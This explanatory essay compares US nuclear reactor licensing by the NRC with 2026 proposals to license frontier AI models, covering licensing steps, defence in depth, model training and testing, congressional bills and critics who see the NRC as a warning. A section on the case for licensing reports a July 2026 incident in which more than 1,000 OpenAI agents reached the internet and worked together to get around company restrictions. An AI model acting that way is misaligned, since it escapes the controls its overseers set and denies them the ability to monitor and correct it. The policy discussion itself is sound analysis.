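# Nuclear Power Regulation as a Model or a Warning for Licensing Frontier AI

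## How a reactor is licensed and what a frontier model is

To build a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, a company must first get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that has licensed and inspected civilian reactors since 1975. Since 2023, some politicians, company heads and scholars have proposed that governments treat the most capable artificial intelligence models in much the same way. Developers would need a licence, which a government grants before an activity starts and can later withdraw. Opponents answer that such regulation nearly stopped American reactor construction and would nearly stop AI development too. Others would adopt safety methods from the nuclear industry without requiring a licence. The disagreement is partly about what happened to nuclear power, and partly about whether software resembles a power station closely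 enough for the comparison to hold.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the US nuclear weapons programme, the job of both promoting the new industry and regulating it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its account of its own history, describes a growing number of critics in the 1960s who thought the AEC's rules were too lax on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974 the criticism was so strong that Congress decided to abolish the agency. Supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different bodies should handle promotion and regulation.

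The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974, split the AEC into the NRC and an energy research agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an official history of the break-up. The NRC kept only the regulation of civilian nuclear activities because critics had seen the AEC's double mandate as a conflict of interest, according to the NRC's summary of its first 50 years. Some lawyers think the conflict is returning. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI*, for example, objects to recent presidential orders that move some licensing authority to the Department of Energy.

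Up to five commissioners run the NRC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and the president picks one as chairman. The agency writes regulations, issues licences, inspects plants, investigates incidents and does its own safety research. When a company breaks the rules, the NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or order the company to change or stop what it is doing. As a last resort, it can revoke the licence.

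The NRC gets most of its budget from the companies it licenses. In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, it asked for 2,606 full-time staff and $892.3 million, of which it planned to collect $756.2 million, about 85 percent, in fees. Taxpayers cover the rest, mainly for activities that Congress has exempted from fees. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviewers' time, so a long review costs an applicant money through both fees and delay.

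### One reactor's path from design to renewal

Under the older licensing route, a company that wants to build a large nuclear plant needs a construction permit and then a separate operating licence. According to Third Way, a Washington policy group, 98 percent of the American plants now operating were licensed this way.

The company starts by describing its design and site in a Safety Analysis Report. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the report contains the design criteria, detailed site data, and an analysis of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. The analysis covers design basis accidents, specified accidents that the reactor must withstand without exceeding set limits. The classic example is the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The company also files an assessment of the plant's environmental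 effects.

NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, and the agency holds a public meeting near the site. The staff then compare the application with the regulations, examining the site's earthquake record, weather, groundwater and nearby population; the reactor's design and expected response to accidents; the company's technical competence; radioactive discharges from normal operation; and the emergency plans. The applicant supplies most of the analysis, and the staff check whether it is sound. They publish their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. A parallel review produces an environmental impact statement, and the public may comment on a draft of it.

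The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, then meets with the applicant and the staff and sends its own report to the commissioners. Congress created the committee in 1957 to advise on the hazards of reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. The NRC restated that purpose in a November 2026 release, carried by Newsroom America as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Under the rule announced in the release, the committee would concentrate on novel issues and would no longer routinely receive licence renewals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive.

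The Atomic Energy Act also requires a public hearing before the NRC may issue a construction permit, even if nobody objects to the plant. That requirement still stood in April 2025, when *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2025) urged Congress to drop it to save months on each application. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts conducts the hearing. Members of the public can submit statements or petition to take part as full parties, who can contest the application.

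The company may not build the parts of the plant that matter for nuclear safety until it has the permit. The NRC sometimes lets it do other site work earlier, provided it restores the site if the agency refuses the permit.

During construction, which NRC inspectors monitor, the company settles the final design and applies for an operating licence. A construction permit does not guarantee that licence, as the NRC reiterated in 2026 about one construction application, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. The new application includes a Final Safety Analysis Report, which covers the plant as built, and a set of technical specifications. These are the plant's operating rules, including the NRC's safety limits for that facility. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again, and the agency holds another hearing only if someone with an affected interest requests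 one.

The company tests pumps, valves, backup power and the containment building before any nuclear fuel arrives. Once the NRC is satisfied, operators load the fuel, start a chain reaction at very low power and raise the output in stages, with more tests at each stage. From then on the NRC keeps its own resident inspectors at the plant. Each site typically has two, and other NRC inspectors visit through the year (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The inspectors check, for instance, that valves close, emergency pumps work, electrical equipment can supply power in an emergency, and the plant could withstand an earthquake or severe storm.

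An initial operating licence lasts up to 40 years. The owner can apply to renew it for 20 more, and can later apply for another 20, as the Nebraska Public Power District is now doing for its Cooper plant. Renewal matters a great deal because the average American plant is about 42 years old.

The rules for this two-step route are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, under which a company can apply once for a combined licence to build and operate. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the results it must obtain, and the NRC allows operation only after verifying them. The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before fuel is due to be loaded, and opponents can then get a hearing only by showing that the plant has not achieved, or will not achieve, the required results. Part 52 also lets a designer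 get a standard design certified for 15 years without tying it to a particular site. A company that uses the certified design does not have to reargue issues the certification settled.

Part 53, which the commissioners affirmed on 25 March 2026, is a third, voluntary route. Parts 50 and 52 were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, while Part 53 is meant to fit other designs too. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) describes a move from prescribed features to demonstrated performance. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, points to the larger role of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the frequency and consequences of accidents by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to them. This technique mostly supplements other analysis under the older parts but is central under Part 53, where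 the applicant proposes the measures of risk that its design will meet. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the NRC's 553-page proposal of July 2026 to rewrite the older parts as well.

Much of the dispute over licensing is about how long it takes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which campaigns for advanced reactors, cited NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven for the two steps of Part 50, assuming a high-quality application. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on renewals within 12. The agency is to enforce those deadlines by limiting the fees it can recover, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

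### Adequate protection and defence in depth

Before licensing a reactor, the NRC must find under the Atomic Energy Act that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. Congress never defined adequate protection, so the NRC uses its judgement to set this minimum standard. It presumes that a plant meets the standard if it complies with the regulations, but it can demand more where it thinks the regulations fall short. In 1987 a federal appeals court, ruling on a suit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The court also held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, although it may when it considers improvements beyond that level.

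Until January 2025 the NRC promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" in its mission statement. After Congress told the agency to take efficiency into account, the NRC adopted a new statement about enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. The test in the statute did not change.

Defence in depth means designing and operating a plant with several independent layers of protection between a hazard and the public, so that safety never depends on one machine, person or calculation. In a typical reactor, the radioactive material is held in ceramic pellets inside sealed metal tubes. A steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a thick containment building encloses the vessel. Separate emergency systems can cool the fuel if the normal ones fail, and evacuation plans exist in case every other layer fails. Having several layers guards against mistakes in the safety analysis,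 because one may still work in an accident that nobody foresaw. This depends on the layers failing independently. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators, so one natural event disabled protections that had seemed independent in the design.

### How companies make and release a frontier model

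A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones overtake older ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses a definition from a 2023 paper on frontier regulation, which reserves the term for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. The choice of definition affects who would need a licence, because a model can be among the most capable of its year without anyone having shown that it is dangerous in this sense.

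A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. The developer first has the model predict each fragment of an enormous quantity of text, computer code and often images from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This runs for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and problems that a computer can mark automatically, until it follows instructions reliably and refuses certain requests.

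Developers learn what a frontier model can do largely by testing it, because they don't design its abilities individually, whereas an engineer specifies the thickness of a reactor vessel. They run standard sets of problems during and after training, hire specialists to provoke bad behaviour, and check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some also let government institutes or private evaluators test a model before release. These tests cover only a sample of what a model might do, so if testers fail to find an ability, the model may lack it or they may have asked in the wrong way.

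Most of the leading American developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets them monitor use, block requests and withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then copy, run and alter these open-weight models, and the publisher cannot recall them. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who wrote about controlling AI chips in 2024, as observing that the spread of a technology through published weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

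A model can be copied like any large file, and a company can run thousands of identical copies at once. American reactors are much less uniform, and the NRC treats each one as unique in its industry digest despite their many similarities. Models also change after release. Developers retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions, connect them to new tools such as web browsers, and replace them with successors within months, while users of open-weight models make their own modifications. A reactor's owner has to apply to the NRC for an amendment to change the terms of the reactor's licence.

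A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that few organisations can afford one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among those in China. These are private companies, whereas governments created nuclear technology and at first kept it to themselves.

### Two different nuclear analogies

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may be thinking of weapons or of power stations, and the two comparisons lead to different institutions. The weapons comparison brings in arms races, deterrence, treaties against the spread of bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It also publishes safety standards, but it does not license power stations. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya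 Sutskever of OpenAI used the IAEA as a model in 2023 when they called for international oversight of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. The power-station comparison concerns what a national regulator such as the NRC requires of companies in its own country. Even if an "IAEA for AI" could not monitor software across borders, a government might still be able to license the developers in its own country.

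Most of the scholarship has been about weapons and international control. Hatz, a researcher on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI governance, and found 43. She sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. She calls the last "relatively new", and all the works she discusses under that heading appeared in 2024 or 2025, while the earliest study she discusses of the first atomic years is from 2015. She suggests that the European Union's AI Act and the founding of national AI safety institutes created the demand for work on domestic regulation.

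Writers in the domestic strand look to the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft, for ways to organise an AI regulator. They recommend a single outside body with its own technical expertise, and oversight from development through testing to deployment. One proposal would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below set thresholds. Others borrow from nuclear liability law or from plants' incident-reporting systems. Hatz describes the strand as "quite optimistic". She does not address in her summary the charge that nuclear regulation stopped nuclear construction, the objection that opponents of AI licensing press hardest.

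Her main finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ too much to copy institutions from one to the other. It can supply concepts, such as theories of deterrence, which give analysts a vocabulary for describing rivalry over AI and exactly how it differs from the Cold War. It can also supply warnings. One author in the review concludes from the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, that rivals will refuse any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead. Old proposals can also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy to an international body.

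Hatz takes almost all her examples of these uses from weapons and diplomacy, but the uses fit power regulation too. Terms such as adequate protection and defence in depth can help people argue about AI even if no country ever licenses a model, and a critic who blames the NRC for the shortage of new reactors is using the analogy as a warning. Hatz included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear case and made recommendations. Writers who think the comparison worthless therefore had little chance of entering the sample, and its general confidence in nuclear lessons is not surprising. Two cautions in the works she reviewed apply especially to claims about how licensing affected an industry. Toby Ord points out that history does not directly show what would have happened otherwise, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out that the nuclear precedent is a single case.

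## The case for licensing frontier AI as reactors are licensed

People who want governments to license frontier models usually start with the limits of compensation. If a chemical plant explodes, insurance, bonds or a compensation fund can pay the victims, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. An October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, argued that these tools fail for a catastrophe because nobody can compensate for the harm afterwards. It concluded that governments must act beforehand, through licences, independent tests before release, and a legal power to halt an activity before it becomes too dangerous. One precedent it cites is nuclear power, which Congress opened to private companies in 1954 only under federal licence.

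This argument depends on catastrophe being a real possibility, and its evidence is what AI companies have said themselves. According to Reuters, Anthropic's draft share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Amodei's figure is a personal judgement, but the argument would hold even if the probability were much lower. It applies less to fraud, discrimination and other harms for which courts can award compensation, so it supports licensing only models that could cause a catastrophe.

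Competition also gives developers a reason to hurry. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, argues that firms skimp on safety to keep up with rivals, that they keep most of the rewards while the public shares the risks, and that their own governance does little to restrain them. According to the Common Dreams article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. A company with such commitments would have to keep paying for its machines during any pause.

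Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who are sponsoring the most restrictive bill in Congress, make the same point by citing the companies' record. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, they note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay work if their models outpaced their safeguards, and accuse all three of racing ahead anyway. Casar called advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck". The two also cite a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, reached the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

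Fines or stricter liability could also make companies more careful, but they don't shift the burden of proof to the company as a licence does. Under licensing, a company has to show that its product is safe enough before anyone may use it, instead of being free to release it until somebody shows that it is harmful. Supporters think this is fair because the developer knows far more about its model than the government or the public does. Reactor licensing also puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

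Salvador takes an example from medicine. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained an antifreeze ingredient, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before a firm could sell a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse. In 1962 Congress extended that to 180 days and began to require trials of whether drugs work. A deadline can shift much of the burden of proof back to the regulator if the product goes on sale when the regulator has not finished in time.

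Supporters also claim that licensing has worked. "Licensing did not destroy the pharmaceutical, aviation, or nuclear industries; it made them safer", according to the Common Dreams piece, which offers no evidence. Opponents dispute this for nuclear power in particular. Salvador's evidence comes from aviation, where he counts two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. He was writing before a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. His count also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people on an aircraft type that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified. Flying is still extremely safe, but pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contribute to that, so his count cannot show how much is due to approving aircraft in advance.

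### Sam Altman's changing position

Both sides quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would set up a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, which could withdraw the licence from a company that broke its safety standards. As a domestic body, the agency would be much closer to the NRC than to the IAEA, which he and two colleagues took as their model for governing superintelligence that same month. *Certified Safe* cites his written answers to senators after the hearing as support for approval regulation, meaning any regime that forbids a product or activity until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and allowed it. It also cites Amodei, a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023, and the head of the research organisation RAND.

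Two years later, Altman sounded like an opponent of licensing. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be to the American lead in AI, and Altman answered that it would be disastrous. This does not flatly contradict his 2023 position, because he had wanted licences only above a threshold and Cruz was asking about AI in general. But Altman did not defend a licence for the most powerful models, so his answer looks like a retreat.

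By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. An Associated Press report, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI as industry leaders at odds with President Trump, who was resisting calls for more oversight. Mandatory rules can require companies to report incidents or hire auditors without making them wait for permission, so OpenAI's request does not by itself mean a return to Altman's 2023 position.

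### Licences for deployment and for development

The best-known academic proposal is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. They define a frontier model by the danger it could pose to public safety, and think three features of such models make ordinary product regulation inadequate.

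A dangerous ability can appear in a model unexpectedly, and its developer may not notice. Once a model is in wide use, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the developer's safeguards. Because developers cannot predict which models will be dangerous, the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposes regulating models that could have such abilities, without waiting for proof. It suggests treating the next generation of the most advanced models this way and using training computation as a first filter. It acknowledges that its definition of these models is too imprecise to write into law.

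Because of these problems, they propose regulating a model throughout its life. A deployment licence would stop a company from releasing a model without permission, but it would do little if thieves had already copied the weights or if the model caused harm during testing. A development licence would apply before or during training and would let the regulator check security and plans before the model is finished. Its nuclear equivalent is the construction permit.

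Anderljung and colleagues are more cautious about licensing than their reputation as its advocates suggests. They want bodies that set safety standards, registration and reporting so that the government knows what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing is one option for enforcement, and another is a supervisory authority that finds and punishes violations. They think governments might license deployment "and potentially" development, and they warn against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

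The proposed standards would give a licensing authority something to check. A developer would assess its model for dangerous abilities and for how well people can control it, and would let outside experts examine it. The results would decide whether the company may release the model freely, with safeguards, or not at all. After release, the developer would watch for new information and repeat the assessment if the model proved more capable than expected. The most advanced models would face stricter measures, such as assessing risk before training and avoiding large jumps in ability between generations, which resembles the staged start-up of a new reactor.

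### Salvador's certification process

*Certified Safe* describes a full approval process in more detail. Salvador based it mainly on the FAA's procedure for certifying a type of aircraft, but its steps are close to those for a reactor. A company that plans to train a model with more computation than a large threshold needs a Training Authorization, the counterpart of a construction permit. This document specifies the model and the training timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow, and records that the regulator has verified the agreed safety and security measures.

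The company then trains the model under monitoring. During training, the company and the regulator draw up a Certification Basis, an itemised list of requirements the model must meet before the company may legally deploy it. The company plans a set of experiments for each requirement. A reactor applicant can read most of the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations before it starts designing, whereas Salvador's applicant would learn them during training. This suits a technology whose abilities emerge during training, but a company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then face a requirement the model cannot meet.

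After training, the company performs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and checks the results against the list. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of legal use and instructions for keeping the model safe after release. The card would serve roughly the same purpose as a reactor's technical specifications.

Salvador acknowledges several possible problems with licensing. A company might evade the process by using a model without permission, for example inside its own offices. A licence required only for public release might not have covered the July 2026 incident, which involved agents at OpenAI. The regulator would have to write requirements specific and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready for release, and find reliable experiments for each. A computation threshold might be a poor way of exempting safe models, and compliance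 costs could slow American innovation.

He therefore asks that, before any such law takes effect, agencies and companies improve their methods of testing models, policymakers start to define readiness for deployment, and researchers find better ways to track and detect the use of computing power. So the most detailed plan for licensing AI was, by his own account, not ready for use in 2024. The plan does show that the steps of licensing fit the steps of building a model. It is harder to say whether a regulator could judge the evidence at each step, because the NRC had the advantage of starting with physical accidents that engineers could calculate.

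### Federal proposals in 2026

The proposals before Congress differ most in what a company may not do without permission. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, forbids the most. It would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, so no licence would be available. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The definition in an earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The change matters because some people would say existing models already do that.

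Advanced systems short of superintelligence would face a pause and then a licence. The pause would apply at once to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president and Congress would have a lot of influence over how long the pause lasted, since they would control the department's appointments and budget. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Besides the company's charter, each model would thus go through two approval stages, as each plant does under the older route for reactors.

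The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders's office likens these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders has also compared a possible AI disaster to the Chernobyl power station accident, so the sponsors draw analogies with both nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

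Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar defended mandatory rules, saying that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

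Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October but has not introduced as a bill, would license companies and then their high-risk systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies valued at $1 billion or more would need the consent of Congress to operate, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years. They would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval before release. Executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown.

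Jayapal modelled her plan on the national bank charter. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, widened the comparison when she endorsed the plan, saying that banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear operators must accept public conditions before they can trade, "and AI companies should be no different". Much of the plan is unrelated to catastrophe, such as its provisions to stop one company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems and to put union and public-interest representatives on boards. It also sorts companies by their value, which is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are, and does not define "AI company". A small developer of harmless software could need a charter, whereas a reactor licence applies to a plant with a known hazard.

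The Common Dreams article proposes that Congress bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public until they hold a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, a power to pause training or deployment that no computing contract could override, and insurance scaled to the plausible harm. Companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would also need a licence for their frontier work.

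Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, is planning a narrower prohibition. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites news reports that his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design more capable ones, until federal guardrails are in place. Employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards would face criminal penalties. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants a ban on both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and an independent AI safety agency.

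Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework on 7 October under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards agency, would write the safety standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Under her framework, developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards. For a company this would feel much like a licence, because it would still have to wait, but an auditor's finding would replace the regulator's decision. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models.

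Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama administration, begins his argument for a new agency with the NRC. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a body of perhaps five members with power to investigate, demand reports, make rules and impose civil penalties. Sunstein says it might also have licensing authority, but adds, "This is not clear." He is firmer about giving it power to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He would like the commission to be independent of the president, though he doubts that Congress can still arrange that.

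Sunstein suggests that the AI commission's rulemaking might generally have to consider costs and benefits, whereas the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. Under this approach, an AI commission could reject a safeguard as too expensive even if it concerned the minimum level of safety. Sunstein calls his notes preliminary and tentative, and does not discuss this difference from nuclear law.

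In September, the Senate Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill under which the government would have to act to stop a model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government and who would run the tests. If a company may release a model unless the government objects, the outcome depends on how much the government can learn in time to object.

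The FRONTIER Act in the House, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote together, has no general approval stage. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power goes further than a licence for public release, because it covers internal use. But the government would have to prove the risk quickly, for a system that the company understands better.

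Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would leave the most to developers. They would have to be able to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The order would come only after a disaster had begun, and a supporter of licensing would say that harm nobody can compensate for may have happened by then.

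### Federal law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The Sanders-Casar bill went to committee with poor prospects in the Republican Congress. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an executive order that Trump signed in June created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. The accord that company heads signed at the White House in September is also voluntary.

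The midterm elections on 3 November changed the prospects for legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These voters may not support licensing, because data centres are unpopular for reasons such as electricity prices that have little to do with dangerous models.

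The new Congress is due to convene on 3 January 2027. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues mention no licensing requirement among her changes. A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members also plans to help write AI bills. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

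The Democrats' majorities in the House and Senate fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto, so Sanders and Casar would need many Republican votes to enact a pause and a new department. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of becoming law because it began with support from both parties and would require much less of companies. The outgoing Congress may still tighten export controls on AI chips through the annual defence bill.

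## The case that nuclear regulation is a warning

Many opponents of licensing accept the comparison between AI and nuclear power but see it as a warning. They say that NRC reviews became so slow and costly that companies almost stopped building reactors, and that the public lost cheap, clean electricity and breathed pollution from coal plants instead. They expect an AI agency to do the same. They argue that the losses would be greater this time because AI is useful in every field and because China would take the lead while American companies waited for approval.

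When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, senators and witnesses named the NRC and the FDA as possible models for an AI agency, and Altman agreed with one senator that the "NRC is a great analogy". *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, published that day in the libertarian magazine Reason, called this a terrible idea because the NRC "has basically regulated the nuclear power industry to near death". It blamed the NRC for extra deaths from pollution and accidents and for extra greenhouse gases. It also argued that new drugs take 12 to 15 years to reach patients, and that the FDA's slow approval causes more deaths than quick approval of some drugs that companies later have to withdraw. The article gives no estimate of the deaths in either case.

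Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument more sweepingly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote of bad ideas that "effectively outlawed fission". He developed the point soon afterwards in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview with the economic policy writer James Pethokoukis. Andreessen said that President Richard Nixon called for 1,000 new nuclear plants and then created the NRC, which "didn't approve a new nuclear power plant for 40 years".

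Some of his details are wrong or imprecise. Ford signed the law that created the NRC, and Andreessen gives the deadline for the 1,000 plants as 1980 in the interview and 2000 in the manifesto. His figure of 40 years can refer only to new projects, since plants already under construction continued to receive operating licences. He also counts the millions of people, mostly in poor countries, who die each year from smoke from wood and other fuels burned at home. The NRC does not regulate power in those countries, so he should count these deaths only if cheaper American reactors would have spread there.

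Andreessen blames the damage on the precautionary principle, which he describes as the idea that nobody should be allowed to introduce a technology until it is proven harmless. He thinks this is why the United States has no all-nuclear electricity grid, and says "it's that same mentality that's being applied to AI". Reactor licensing does not require proof that a reactor is harmless, because the courts have held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. His complaint is stronger as a claim about how officials behave in practice.

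The claim that losing AI would be worse than losing nuclear power depends on AI's range of uses. A utility that cannot build a reactor can still burn gas or coal, with some harm to health and the climate. A government that held back a general-purpose model would hold back drug research, engineering and education at the same time. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He describes the deaths that AI would have prevented as a form of murder.

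Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the premise about AI but uses the internet as his precedent. In 2024 he told Pethokoukis, in *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, that AI is the most important general-purpose technology of our time and will affect every sector of the economy. In the 1990s, Congress and the Clinton administration deliberately left the internet without a special regulator. Thierer was glad that a Senate working group had just declined to recommend general licensing or a "Federal Computer Commission" for AI.

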